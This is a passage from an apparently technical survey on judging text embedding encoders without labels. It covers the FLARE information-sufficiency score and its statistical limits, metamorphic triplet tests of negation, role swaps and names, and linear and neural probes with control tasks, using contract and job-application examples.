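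On the film-rating data, lower scores went with better performance, and the paper reports correlations without their signs. The firm has no labels to show which way the relationship runs, so it would not know whether to pick the encoder with the highest score or the lowest.

### Predicting one encoder's vectors from another's

*When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) compares encoders with each other instead of with an ideal shape. Suppose encoder A records both a contract's subject and whether its terms favour the buyer, while encoder B records only the subject. Someone could work out B's vector for a contract from A's, but not the reverse, because A contains all the information in B and more.

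A theorem that Darrin and colleagues adapt from 1950s statistics makes this precise. If A's vectors are enough to reproduce B's, then on every possible classification task the best classifier using A makes no more errors than the best one using B. The converse also holds. Real encoders almost never reproduce each other perfectly, so Darrin and colleagues measure how much one encoder helps to predict another. They call this information sufficiency:

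I(U → V) = H(V) − H(V | U)

H(V) is the uncertainty about the target encoder's vector for a text, and H(V | U) is the uncertainty that remains once the source encoder's vector for the same text is known. If V were a single number following a bell curve with variance 1, and knowing U reduced the variance to 0.25, the information sufficiency would be ½ log(1/0.25) = 0.69. If knowing U reduced the variance only to 0.81, it would be 0.11.

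To estimate the two uncertainties, Darrin and colleagues fitted mixtures of eight bell curves to the vectors. They ranked each encoder by its median score against all the others. Across 34 text encoders, this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with average results on MTEB. Ranking by dimension alone gave 0.62 and by model size 0.41, so the method captured more than the tendency of bigger encoders to do better. A simpler version, which measured only the average error in reconstructing one encoder's vectors from another's, reached 0.84.

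FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues published in April 2026, keeps this framework but replaces the mixtures of bell curves, which they argue become unreliable when vectors have thousands of entries. It uses normalizing flows instead. A normalizing flow is a neural network T that turns complicated data into simple bell-curve noise through a series of reversible steps. The probability density of a vector v then follows from

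log p(v) = log p₀(T(v)) + log |det J(v)|

where p₀ is the density of the noise and the last term measures how much T stretches or squeezes the space around v. For a single number with a standard deviation of 2, for example, T could simply halve it. The last term would be log ½, because a bell curve twice as wide is half as high.

FLARE works as follows:

1. Run every text in the collection through all the encoders in the pool.
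2. Pick a source encoder U to be scored and a target encoder V. Train a flow on V's vectors alone. The average of −log p(v) on texts held back from training estimates H(V).
3. Copy this flow and add a branch that feeds in U's vector for the same text. The branch has no effect at the start, and training then lets it use whatever in U helps to predict V. The new average estimates H(V | U).
4. Subtract the second estimate from the first and divide by the dimension of V, since longer vectors have more uncertainty to remove.
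5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with every other encoder as the target, and give U the median of the results.

The encoder with the highest median ranks first. The result depends on the pool, so scores from different pools or collections are not comparable.

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on 11 datasets and eight encoders. To avoid data leakage, they chose datasets released after the encoders' training data ended. They used the labels only afterwards, to rank the encoders by actual performance and compare that ranking with FLARE's. The table gives the average rank correlations. EMIR is the original method of Darrin and colleagues.

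| Score | Classification | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Silhouette | −0.06 | 0.56 | −0.03 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| Uniformity | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| EMIR | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| IsoScore | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.45 | 0.29 | −0.27 |

FLARE was the only method with a positive correlation on every dataset. The three shape scores were close to useless on average, although the silhouette score did reasonably well on similarity. The comparison left out effective rank and Persistence.

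Jiang and colleagues attribute the fall in EMIR's correlation, from 0.90 to −0.12, to the high dimension of modern vectors, but their test does not separate this effect from that of a small pool of encoders. Six of their eight encoders produce vectors with at least 3,584 entries. Darrin and colleagues had already found that EMIR works badly on text when the pool is small, because it then favours encoders that resemble the few others available. It needed about 15 encoders to reach a correlation of 0.8.

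### How much eight encoders can show

With eight encoders, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σd²/84

where d is the difference between an encoder's positions in the two rankings. Two unrelated rankings of eight items will often agree fairly well by luck. By the usual 5 per cent standard, a correlation on a single dataset has to reach about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. FLARE reached that level on seven of the 11 datasets. On three others its correlation was 0.43, which is unremarkable for two random orderings. For a single correlation of 0.69, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.94.

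Eleven datasets are better evidence than one, but they are not 11 independent tests, because the same eight encoders appear in all of them. Jiang and colleagues also compared every pair of encoders on every dataset, making 308 comparisons. FLARE picked the better encoder in 73.1 per cent of them. The researchers calculate that the odds of this happening by luck are less than one in a quadrillion, but their calculation treats the comparisons as independent. There are only 28 different pairs, and an encoder that is weak on every dataset repeatedly loses the same comparisons.

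Two of the eight encoders are much smaller than the rest, with dimensions of 384 and 768, and they usually did worst. Suppose a score ranked the six large encoders above the two small ones, but ordered the encoders within each group at random. If the small ones really were the worst, its average correlation with the true ranking would be 0.57. A method that only separates large encoders from small ones could therefore achieve most of the 0.69 correlation.

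Jiang and colleagues do not report a baseline of this kind, but the average results they publish for each encoder are enough to calculate one. The next table compares those averages with two rankings of the encoders, one by dimension alone and one by overall FLARE score.

| Ranking | Classification | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By dimension | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
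| By overall FLARE score | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Dimension does slightly better than FLARE in every column. The published averages are rounded, and gaps this small mean little with eight encoders, so the results don't show that dimension is the better guide. But the experiment gives no good reason to prefer FLARE, which takes about 75 hours on a graphics processor, to reading each encoder's dimension from its documentation.

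There is some evidence that FLARE can also distinguish among the large encoders. Its top three included at least two of the true top three on 10 of the 11 datasets, and the average overlap was 2.3. Picking three of the eight encoders at random would give an average of 1.1. But four of the eight are versions of the language model Mistral-7B, and they are strong, so a fairer comparison would pick three of those four at random. That would give an average of 1.8, which is still below FLARE's 2.3.

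The Mistral family may have an advantage in FLARE's ranking. Each encoder has seven targets, so its median is its fourth-highest score. A Mistral encoder has three close relatives among its targets, and if these are the easiest to predict, they account for its top three scores. Its median is then its best score against an unrelated encoder. For an encoder with no relatives in the pool, the median is its fourth-best score against unrelated encoders, which is a less favourable measure. Darrin and colleagues found that encoders with similar designs predict each other well. Mistral encoders took all of the top three places on nine of the 11 datasets in FLARE's results, but on only five in the labelled results.

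The ranking is also sensitive to how FLARE combines the scores. Using the mean instead of the median lowers the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.52, and leaving out H(V) lowers it to 0.21. For any one target, H(V) is the same whichever encoder is the source, so leaving it out can change how scores for different targets compare but not the order of the sources for each target. Much of FLARE's success therefore depends on putting the targets on a common scale.

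A firm that wants to try information sufficiency should compare more than eight encoders, drawn from many families with no more than a few from each, and check whether the ranking differs from one by dimension. The smallest dataset in the FLARE experiment had 2,900 texts and most had over 13,000, so a contract archive may have enough text, but a set of 500 applications probably does not. Jiang and colleagues found that rankings stayed stable when they used only 20 to 40 per cent of the held-back texts, but they had already trained the flows on the full training set.

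### Errors that the whole pool shares

FLARE seems to give a low score to a single encoder whose vectors have been shuffled, but it would miss the same shuffle applied to all eight encoders. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the source vectors so that they no longer belonged to the same texts as the target vectors, the average correlation with labelled results fell from 0.70 to about −0.40. If all eight encoders were shuffled in the same way, however, every source vector would still be paired with the same target vectors as before, so the scores would not change. FLARE measures agreement between encoders, so encoders that share an error can still score well.

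An encoder can therefore score higher because it shares a bias with the rest of the pool. Suppose each target vector has two independent numbers, both with variance 1. One reflects an applicant's skills and the other the gender suggested by the applicant's name. Encoder A predicts both fairly well and leaves a variance of 0.25 in each. Encoder B predicts skills slightly better, leaving 0.20, but ignores gender completely. Their scores, divided by the two dimensions, are

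A: (0.69 + 0.69)/2 = 0.69

B: (0.80 + 0)/2 = 0.40

Encoder A scores much higher than encoder B, but B would be the better choice for ranking the firm's applicants. If the targets had not recorded gender, B would have scored 0.80 and A 0.69.

This follows from the theorem behind the method. A sufficient encoder is at least as good on every classification task, including guessing an applicant's gender from an application. Recording gender is not in itself a bias, as the sentences about "he" and "she" showed, but a firm that screens applications may not want to favour encoders that do it.

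The theorem also concerns the best possible classifier, whereas the firm ranks texts by cosine similarity. Stretching an encoder's vectors along one direction would preserve their information and so, in principle, the encoder's score as a source, but it would change the cosine similarities and could ruin a search. The correlation of 0.72 on retrieval suggests that more informative vectors often give more useful cosine similarities in practice. However, FLARE used only the passages in those datasets, not the queries, so it could not detect an encoder that places questions far from their answers.

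Errors of omission are just as hard to detect. If every encoder in the pool gives nearly the same vector to "The supplier shall bear the cost" and "The supplier shall not bear the cost", a new encoder that separated them would score no higher, because the difference does not appear in any of the vectors it has to predict. Adding encoders helps only if they do not make the same mistake, and even then the median gives them little weight as long as most of the pool makes it. The firm can find the mistake much more directly by comparing the vectors of two clauses that a lawyer knows are opposites.

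## Testing meaning by editing sentences

Nobody knows the correct vector for "The supplier shall bear the cost of delivery", but adding "not" reverses the clause's meaning. A tester can add the "not" and check whether the vector changes accordingly. This is metamorphic testing, which avoids the oracle problem (the lack of a known correct output) by checking relations between outputs.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication:

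Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the system under test, Rᵢ is a relation between its inputs, and Rₒ is the relation that should then hold between its outputs. For an encoder, Rᵢ might be "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ "the two vectors are close". The test fails when Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from 44 papers. In the most common kind, the outputs should be equivalent after an edit that keeps the meaning, and in the next most common, they should differ after an edit that changes it. Whether an edit keeps the meaning can depend on the task. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing "good" to "excellent" in a film review, which should not alter a verdict of "positive". But Cho and colleagues point out that a system that scores the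 strength of the sentiment may correctly rate "superb" above "great".

A pass does not prove that the output was right. In about 27 per cent of Cho and colleagues' tests of language models, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong.

Testers combine edits that keep a sentence's meaning with edits that change it, because an encoder can pass either kind of test without representing meaning. An encoder that gives every text the same vector passes every test in which the meaning stays the same, and one that gives every text a random vector passes nearly every test in which the meaning changes.

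### Triplet accuracy

A triplet consists of a sentence s, a paraphrase p, and a foil f, which is a near-copy of s with a different meaning. The encoder passes if it places the paraphrase closer to the sentence than the foil. Triplet accuracy is the proportion of n triplets that it passes:

triplet accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[cos(sᵢ, pᵢ) > cos(sᵢ, fᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Suppose an encoder produces these vectors:

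| | Text | Vector | Cosine with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | The supplier shall bear the cost of delivery. | (4, 3) | 1 |
| p | The vendor pays for shipping. | (0, 5) | 0.60 |
| f | The supplier shall not bear the cost of delivery. | (3, 4) | 0.96 |

The foil is closer than the paraphrase, so this triplet counts as 0. If the encoder passed three other triplets, its accuracy would be 0.75.

Random vectors would score about 50 per cent, and so would an encoder whose vectors had been shuffled. Scores based on the vectors alone cannot detect this shuffling. The precision of the result depends on the number of triplets. With 100 triplets, an accuracy of 70 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 61 to 79 per cent.

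Some researchers use a related measure called AUROC, which pools all the pairs and gives the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings. AUROC is 1 if every pair with the same meaning scores higher than every pair with different meanings, 0 if the reverse is true, and 0.5 for guessing.

### Generating foils with Sentence Smith

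A lawyer could write a few dozen foils by hand. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, describe a program that generates thousands:

1. A parser turns the sentence into a graph of its meaning. The nodes stand for things and events, and the links record who does what to whom.
2. The program makes one of five changes to the graph.
3. A language model turns the altered graph back into a sentence.
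4. An inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, compares the new sentence with the original. The program keeps the new sentence only if the inference model is more than 90 per cent confident that the two contradict each other.

For the sentence "The supplier warned the buyer about the heavy crates", the five changes might give:

| Change | Result |
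|---|---|
| Negation | The supplier did not warn the buyer about the heavy crates. |
| Antonym | The supplier warned the buyer about the light crates. |
| Role swap | The buyer warned the supplier about the heavy crates. |
| Detail removed | The supplier warned the buyer about the crates. |
| Broader term (hypernym) | The supplier warned the buyer about the heavy containers. |

Li and colleagues applied this method to two collections of paraphrases. They obtained 1,737 triplets from PAWS, whose paraphrases mostly reuse the words of the original, and 11,456 from a collection written by ChatGPT, whose paraphrases vary the wording much more.

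Two people then checked 100 foils from each set. They found that the meaning had changed in 98 to 100 per cent of them, but that 34 to 45 per cent were less fluent than the original. This check did not cover the paraphrases.

Some of the published examples also have flaws. In one foil, the surname "Willetts" has become "Blankts", so an encoder could place the foil far from the original sentence because of the odd name rather than the intended change. Another foil is supposed to remove a detail, but it changes "not known" to "known", which reverses the meaning. The filter probably favours such cases, since removing an ordinary detail seldom creates a contradiction.

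Li and colleagues tested 29 encoders. Triplet accuracy averaged about 92 per cent on the PAWS set but 58 per cent on the ChatGPT set. Accuracy on the ChatGPT set ranged from 33 to 82 per cent, and six encoders did worse than guessing.

They also give a percentage for each kind of change, with 31 for antonyms, 29 for negation, 21 for role swaps, 10 for removed details and 9 for broader terms. They present each figure as the percentage of cases in which that change misled an encoder, and conclude that encoders handle negation poorly. But the figures are probably shares of all failures, because they add up to 100 and each is lower than the overall failure rate of 42 per cent on the ChatGPT set. If so, the figure for negation is high partly because so many of the triplets use negation.

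The next table corrects for this. Its last column gives the estimated failure rate for each change on the ChatGPT set, where nearly all the failures occurred.

| Change | Share of triplets (%) | Published figure (%) | Estimated failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role swap | 15.3 | 20.8 | 57 |
| Detail removed | 9.6 | 10.3 | 45 |
| Broader term | 8.2 | 8.7 | 44 |
| Antonym | 30.4 | 31.0 | 42 |
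| Negation | 36.5 | 29.2 | 33 |

On this reading, role swaps are the hardest change and negation is the easiest, although encoders still fail on a third of the negated foils. Role swaps matter in contracts, where "the supplier shall compensate the buyer" and "the buyer shall compensate the supplier" contain the same words.

The ranking of encoders does not depend much on how strict the filter is. When Li and colleagues used less clear-cut foils, which the inference model had rated as probably neutral, the new ranking correlated at 0.91 with the original. The correlation with the MTEB leaderboard ranking was only 0.54. Of the 29 encoders, the best on MTEB came 19th on the triplets, and the best on the triplets came 16th on MTEB. A high MTEB ranking is therefore weak evidence that an encoder can tell a clause from its opposite.

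Sentence Smith works in English, but *ALEE* (2026) tests encoders in other languages by applying four of Sentence Smith's changes to English source texts.

### Negation

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested negation separately, using sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. A program made a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair, and Cao checked whether an encoder placed the first sentence closer to this copy or to the second sentence.

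One example compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated copy of itself and with a headline that people had rated as almost identical in meaning. The encoder gte-base gave the headline a similarity of 0.82 and the negated copy 0.94. Of the nine encoders in this example, eight scored the negated copy higher and one scored the two equally.

The example is worse than the average. For pairs people had rated very similar, the study's eight main encoders placed the sentence closer to its partner than to its negated copy in 77 per cent of cases. For pairs people had rated very dissimilar, the negated copy was closer in 99 per cent of cases. The second result is not clearly an error, because a sentence and its negation at least share a topic.

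Cao also used a harder benchmark that combines negation with antonyms. For example, an encoder has to match "The goods are sound" with "The goods are not defective" rather than "The goods are defective" or "The goods are not sound". Guessing would be right a third of the time. The eight encoders averaged 59 per cent, while two older ones scored 31 and 35 per cent. Of three encoders built from large language models, one scored 82 per cent but the others scored only 59 and 55, so starting from a language model does not solve the problem by itself.

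The vectors often contain more information about negation than cosine similarity uses. Cao gave more weight to the vector entries that helped to separate paraphrases from negated sentences. Weights learned from only 200 labelled examples raised the average on the harder benchmark from 59 to 74 per cent without changing the encoders.

Results also differ greatly between encoders and texts. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares the similarity scores of sentences after negation with their scores after fuzzing, a milder alteration. It measures the overlap between the two sets of scores on a scale from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (indistinguishable). The overlap ranged from 0.02 to 0.98, depending on the encoder and data.

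Whether a negated clause should be represented close to the original depends on the task. When a lawyer asks who pays for damaged goods, a search engine should return both "The supplier shall bear the cost" and "The supplier shall not bear the cost". A program that checks whether two contracts agree must tell the two clauses apart. The firm should decide which task it needs the representation for before it counts this closeness as a fault.

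### Opposites share words and paraphrases often do not

The failures so far may occur because an encoder doesn't register the change in meaning, or because it registers the change but gives more weight to the wording. Jaccard similarity measures shared wording by dividing the number of distinct words that two texts have in common by the number of distinct words across both. In the delivery triplet, the clause and its negation share seven of eight words, which gives 0.88. The clause and its paraphrase share only "the" out of 11 words, which gives 0.09. A program that only counted shared words would therefore get this triplet wrong.

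This pattern is common because negating a sentence usually means adding a word, while paraphrasing it means replacing many. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) measured how far different edits moved a sentence's vector. The table shows the average angle in degrees for three of the paper's seven models. SimCSE is a sentence encoder trained contrastively, and Llama 3 is a text-generating language model.

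| Edit | Sentence-BERT | SimCSE | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 18.1 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| One word replaced by an antonym | 27.2 | 21.0 | 17.0 |
| Negation | 38.5 | 26.8 | 21.8 |
| Paraphrase | 42.6 | 26.2 | 27.2 |
| Words put in a different order | 19.5 | 15.0 | 38.3 |

The models respond to meaning, but a complete rewording can have a larger effect. In all seven models, replacing a word with an antonym moved the vector further than replacing it with a synonym, although both edits change the wording by about the same amount. Paraphrases moved the vector further than antonyms in all seven models, and further than negation in six. Without the synonym comparison, these paraphrase results would suggest that the models hardly respond to meaning.

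*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors due to shared words occur throughout a model's layers. Contrastive training reduces these errors but does not remove them.

A test set can easily exaggerate the problem. *MeTMaP* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 encoders with seven distance measures, using triplets in which the sentence with the wrong meaning was closer in structure to the original than the paraphrase was. The best of the 203 combinations was right only 41.5 per cent of the time. If each triplet is a choice between two sentences, that is worse than guessing, which suggests that the encoders were responding to wording, not that their vectors contained no information about meaning.

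### Crossing meaning with wording

To separate the two explanations, a tester can vary meaning and wording independently. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, does this with a 2 by 2 design. Each starting sentence, or anchor, has four variants. For the anchor "The supplier shall bear the cost of delivery", they could be:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The supplier shall pay the cost of delivery. | The vendor pays for shipping. |
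| Opposite meaning | The customer shall bear the cost of delivery. | The buyer pays for shipping. |

Both sentences in the left column have a Jaccard similarity of 0.75 with the anchor, and both in the right column have 0.09. Within a column, only a difference in meaning can explain a consistent difference in score.

Suppose an encoder gives the four variants these cosine similarities with the anchor:

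| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A naive test set contains only opposites in similar words and paraphrases in different words, since people tend to write both that way. The encoder fails this test because it scores the opposite higher than the paraphrase, 0.90 to 0.65. If other anchors gave similar scores, the AUROC would be 0. The same encoder, with the same scores, passes in the balanced design because the sentence with the same meaning scores higher in both columns, 0.95 to 0.90 for similar words and 0.65 to 0.60 for different words. If other anchors gave similar scores here too, the AUROC within each column would be 1.

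Frias found a less extreme version of this in real encoders. The study tested nine configurations of seven encoders on two tasks, for 18 combinations. When Frias kept only the naive comparison, the AUROC was 0 in 13 of the 18 and no higher than 0.04 in the others. With all four variants and a separate comparison for each level of wording, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. So even in a fair test, some encoders were no better than guessing, while others distinguished the meanings fairly well.

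The confound also misled Frias during the study. In an early comparison, rewording a sentence moved its vector 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversing its meaning did, in all 180 cases. When both edits kept the wording equally similar to the original, reversing the meaning moved the vector farther in 29 of 36 comparisons.

These corpora are very small. Each task has ten anchors, so there are ten pairs in each of the four groups and 80 pairs altogether. One person labelled all the pairs, which are short instructions of the kind found in one project on software and clinical work. Most of the confidence intervals for individual encoders include 0.5, so the results are too uncertain to rank the encoders reliably. The study provides much stronger evidence that a naive test set can invert a result, since the effect appeared in all 18 combinations and has a simple explanation.

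Sentence Smith's two sets of triplets show a similar pattern on a larger scale. The average Jaccard similarity between a sentence and its paraphrase is 0.90 in the PAWS set and 0.40 in the ChatGPT set, and the average failure rate rises from 8 to 42 per cent. The source texts also differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But the encoder LaBSE ranked first of the 29 on the PAWS set with 97 per cent and scored only 55 per cent on the ChatGPT set, which suggests that at least one of the sets measures something besides sensitivity to meaning.

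Passing a triplet with a reworded paraphrase is therefore good evidence that an encoder registers the difference in meaning, but failing one is ambiguous. A failure still matters to the firm, because its lawyers will rarely search in the exact words of a contract. If the encoder separates meanings in the balanced design, where the wording is matched, reweighting the vectors as Cao did may be enough. Otherwise, the firm probably needs a different encoder.

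The firm could make a balanced test quickly. A lawyer could choose 25 clauses from its own contracts and write four variants of each, which would give 50 comparisons between a sentence with the same meaning and one with the opposite meaning. Some of the edits should change a number or weaken "must" to "should". The encoder that Frias tested did worse on these changes than on negation in two other corpora, which had 56 altered instructions in total, although the wording in those corpora was not balanced.

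A fixed cut-off such as "treat clauses as equivalent above 0.8" needs particular care because the right cut-off depends on how similar the wording is. In the invented example, it lies between 0.90 and 0.95 for similar wording and between 0.60 and 0.65 for different wording. In Frias's data, the best cut-offs for similar and different wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median difference of 0.26.

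### Shared names and shared plots

Names are a special case of shared wording. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compares three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second tells the same plot in different words, and its character is called Jelani. In the third, Alejandro hunts the injured bird and eats it. Of 14 encoders, 13 placed the first story closer to the third, which shares the character's name, than to the second, which shares the plot.

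Other words could explain this result, since the first and third stories also share "injured", "he" and "food". In a further experiment that isolates the names, Manchanda and Shivaswamy wrote ten triplets in which the text with the same meaning as the first had different names and the text with a different meaning had the same names. The AUROC was between 0.07 and 0.36 for 13 of the 14 encoders and 0.71 for Google's Gemini. When they gave all three texts in each triplet identical names and changed nothing else, the AUROC rose to between 0.92 and 1.00 for all 14. Ten triplets are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but a change this large in every encoder is unlikely to be due to chance.

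Manchanda and Shivaswamy also replaced the names of people and countries in summaries of films and books, making 20 versions of each summary. The average similarity between versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the encoder. They argue that it should be close to 1, but this is too strict because a story set in France differs in meaning from one set in Belgium. They also give no figure for unrelated plots to compare these averages with.

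Deleting the names may help when they are irrelevant to the task. Manchanda and Shivaswamy used language models to remove names from machine-written summaries, then compared encoder scores with human ratings of 1,600 summaries. The rank correlation improved for 13 of the 14 encoders, in one case from 0.25 to 0.33, and fell for the other.

In the firm's contract archive, this effect could make two unrelated agreements with the same customer look more alike than two equivalent clauses in agreements with different customers. This is useful to a lawyer looking for a particular customer, but it gets in the way when the search is by subject. Names in job applications also raise the problem of unequal treatment, and checking for that requires testing the decisions themselves.

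### Where labels return unnoticed

Metamorphic tests need no labels for the texts that the firm wants to search or rank, but many depend on labels elsewhere, most obviously for their paraphrases. People judged the sentence pairs in PAWS, Cao selected paraphrases by their human ratings, and Wang and colleagues drew their sentences from six labelled datasets. Li and colleagues' larger set uses paraphrases from ChatGPT instead, which assumes that they keep the original meaning. If some do not, an encoder that correctly separates them from the original may fail the triplet.

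Sentence Smith's tools rely on more human judgement. Its parser learned from sentences that people annotated with meaning graphs, and its antonyms and broader terms come from WordNet, a hand-compiled database of word meanings. Its inference model learned from labelled sentence pairs, as Sentence-BERT did. If the filter and an encoder both fail to recognise some kind of contradiction, the filter will remove the foils that would have revealed the encoder's failure. The stable ranking under a looser filter does not rule this out, because Li and colleagues used the same inference model with both filters.

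Using one encoder to evaluate another's results is even riskier. Terragni's group compared language models' answers using a similarity score from paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small BERT-like encoder. Answers with a similarity above 0.8 counted as equivalent and those below 0.4 as different. Cho and colleagues chose these cut-offs by checking examples by hand. In the question-answering tests, 31 per cent of the false alarms occurred because the encoder did not score "unknown" and a similar reply as equivalent.

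Manchanda and Shivaswamy also tested this encoder. It had an AUROC of 0.14 on their triplets, so it would usually have scored the text with the right names above the text with the right meaning. If a firm used such an encoder to discard doubtful paraphrases before testing another one, it would tend to remove those with the least familiar wording, which are the most likely to make the other encoder fail.

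## Finding out which properties the vectors carry

Editing a sentence shows whether an encoder reacts to one chosen change. A firm that screens job applications also needs to know whether the vectors reveal other properties, such as an applicant's gender or dialect. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the vectors while the encoder stays fixed.

### Training a probe

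For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v + b)))

where v is a text's vector and p is the predicted probability that the text has the property. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. In the earlier two-number example, "He is an accountant" had the vector (3, 4) and "She is an accountant" had (−3, 4). With w = (1, 0) and b = 0, the probe gives the first sentence a 95 per cent probability of being about a man and the second 5 per cent. A more powerful probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network.

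A probe needs labels for the property, but not for the final task. The firm does not know which applicants deserve an interview, but it can often tell an applicant's gender from a title or pronoun. It can delete those words, run the rest of the application through the encoder and train a probe to predict the gender. It could also train the probe on public biographies, if it assumes they resemble its applications. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's gender classifier for edited biographies worked in much the same way.

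A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 80 per cent of applicants are women, a probe that always answers "woman" is right 80 per cent of the time. Another baseline is a probe's accuracy on an untrained encoder. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained probes to identify parts of speech from GPT-2's vectors. One probe, a small neural network, was right 94.0 per cent of the time. When they replaced all of GPT-2's parameters with random numbers, it was still right 47.9 per cent of the time. That is well above the 12.6 per cent from always guessing the most common part of speech, because even random processing leaves traces of which word went in.

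In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such results to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and the standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes and several other tools can also produce plausible findings about networks that have learned nothing.

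A probe may also detect a different property from the one it is meant to detect. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses probes that try to detect whether a language model has trained on a given text. One such probe had an AUROC of 0.70 on a test set whose "seen" texts were older than its "unseen" ones. On texts that did not differ in date, and with another model, it scored 0.52 to 0.54, little better than guessing. Much of its apparent success may therefore have come from differences in topic and style. Similarly, if most of the firm's female applicants applied this year and most of the men last year, a gender probe could succeed by recognising this year's application form. Braun proposes comparing the probe with the best classifier that uses only such surface differences.

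### When the probe learns the property itself

In a contract, "tenant" and "rent" are nearly always nouns. If the vectors only identify each word, a powerful probe can memorise a list of nouns from its training labels and score well, even though the encoder does not represent nouns as a class. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that as long as the vectors preserve the whole text, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

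They devised control tasks to measure this. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so "tenant" might always count as a verb and "pay" as an adjective. The encoder cannot have learned these labels from ordinary text. The probe has to recognise the word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang then calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

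Suppose a firm wants to know whether word vectors record that a word such as "lessor" names a party to a contract. The figures in this example are invented.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94 | 60 | 34 |
| Small neural network | 96 | 91 | 5 |

The neural network can memorise almost any labelling of the words, so its 96 per cent accuracy is weak evidence of what the vectors carry, and the linear probe's 94 per cent is stronger evidence.

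Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern with ELMo, a contextual encoder from shortly before BERT. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and random labels with 71.2, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

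Comparing two sets of vectors by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make individual words easier to recognise.

That explanation implies that accuracy on random labels depends on the vectors as well as the probe, which is a weakness in the method. Li and colleagues confirmed this dependence in their GPT-2 experiment. When they randomised the model's parameters, accuracy on the control task fell from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent for the neural network probe and from 48.8 to 35.8 per cent for the linear probe. If the control task measured only the probe's ability to memorise, accuracy should have stayed the same. An encoder can therefore get a low selectivity score because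 it represents individual words clearly, which is not a fault.

Li and colleagues also tested a method that replaces the probe with a learned prompt, a series of vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself gives the label. This was the least selective of their three methods on the random-label test, but it looked the best on the random-model test because its accuracy fell from 94.3 to 13.1 per cent, barely above the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The firm would do well to run both controls and distrust a result that passes only one.

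Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks are also hard to apply to whole texts. Each application occurs only once, so memorising its random label does not help with new applications, and even a powerful probe will score about 50 per cent on the control. But first names recur, and a gender probe could memorise them. To check for this, the firm could train the probe on applications with one set of first names and test it on applications with a different set. A probe that had only memorised that "Maria" goes with "woman" would fail on "Ingrid".

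### Measuring information in bits

Pimentel and colleagues, as summarised by Belinkov, argue for using the most powerful probe available. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information I(z; v), which measures how much information a vector v carries about a property z. The information sufficiency in FLARE has the same form, but it measures how much information a vector carries about another encoder's vector.

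If half of the applicants are women, the initial uncertainty about gender is 1 bit. A probe's average loss on new applications, measured in bits, estimates the remaining uncertainty but tends to overstate it, because the probe may not use all the information in the vector. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.5 bits, the vectors contain an estimated 0.5 bits or more of information about gender. If a more powerful neural network probe has a loss of 0.3 bits, it raises that minimum to 0.7 bits, which is closer to the true amount.

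For a baseline, Pimentel and colleagues apply a control function c, which transforms the vector, and calculate how much information the transformation loses:

gain = I(z; v) − I(z; c(v))

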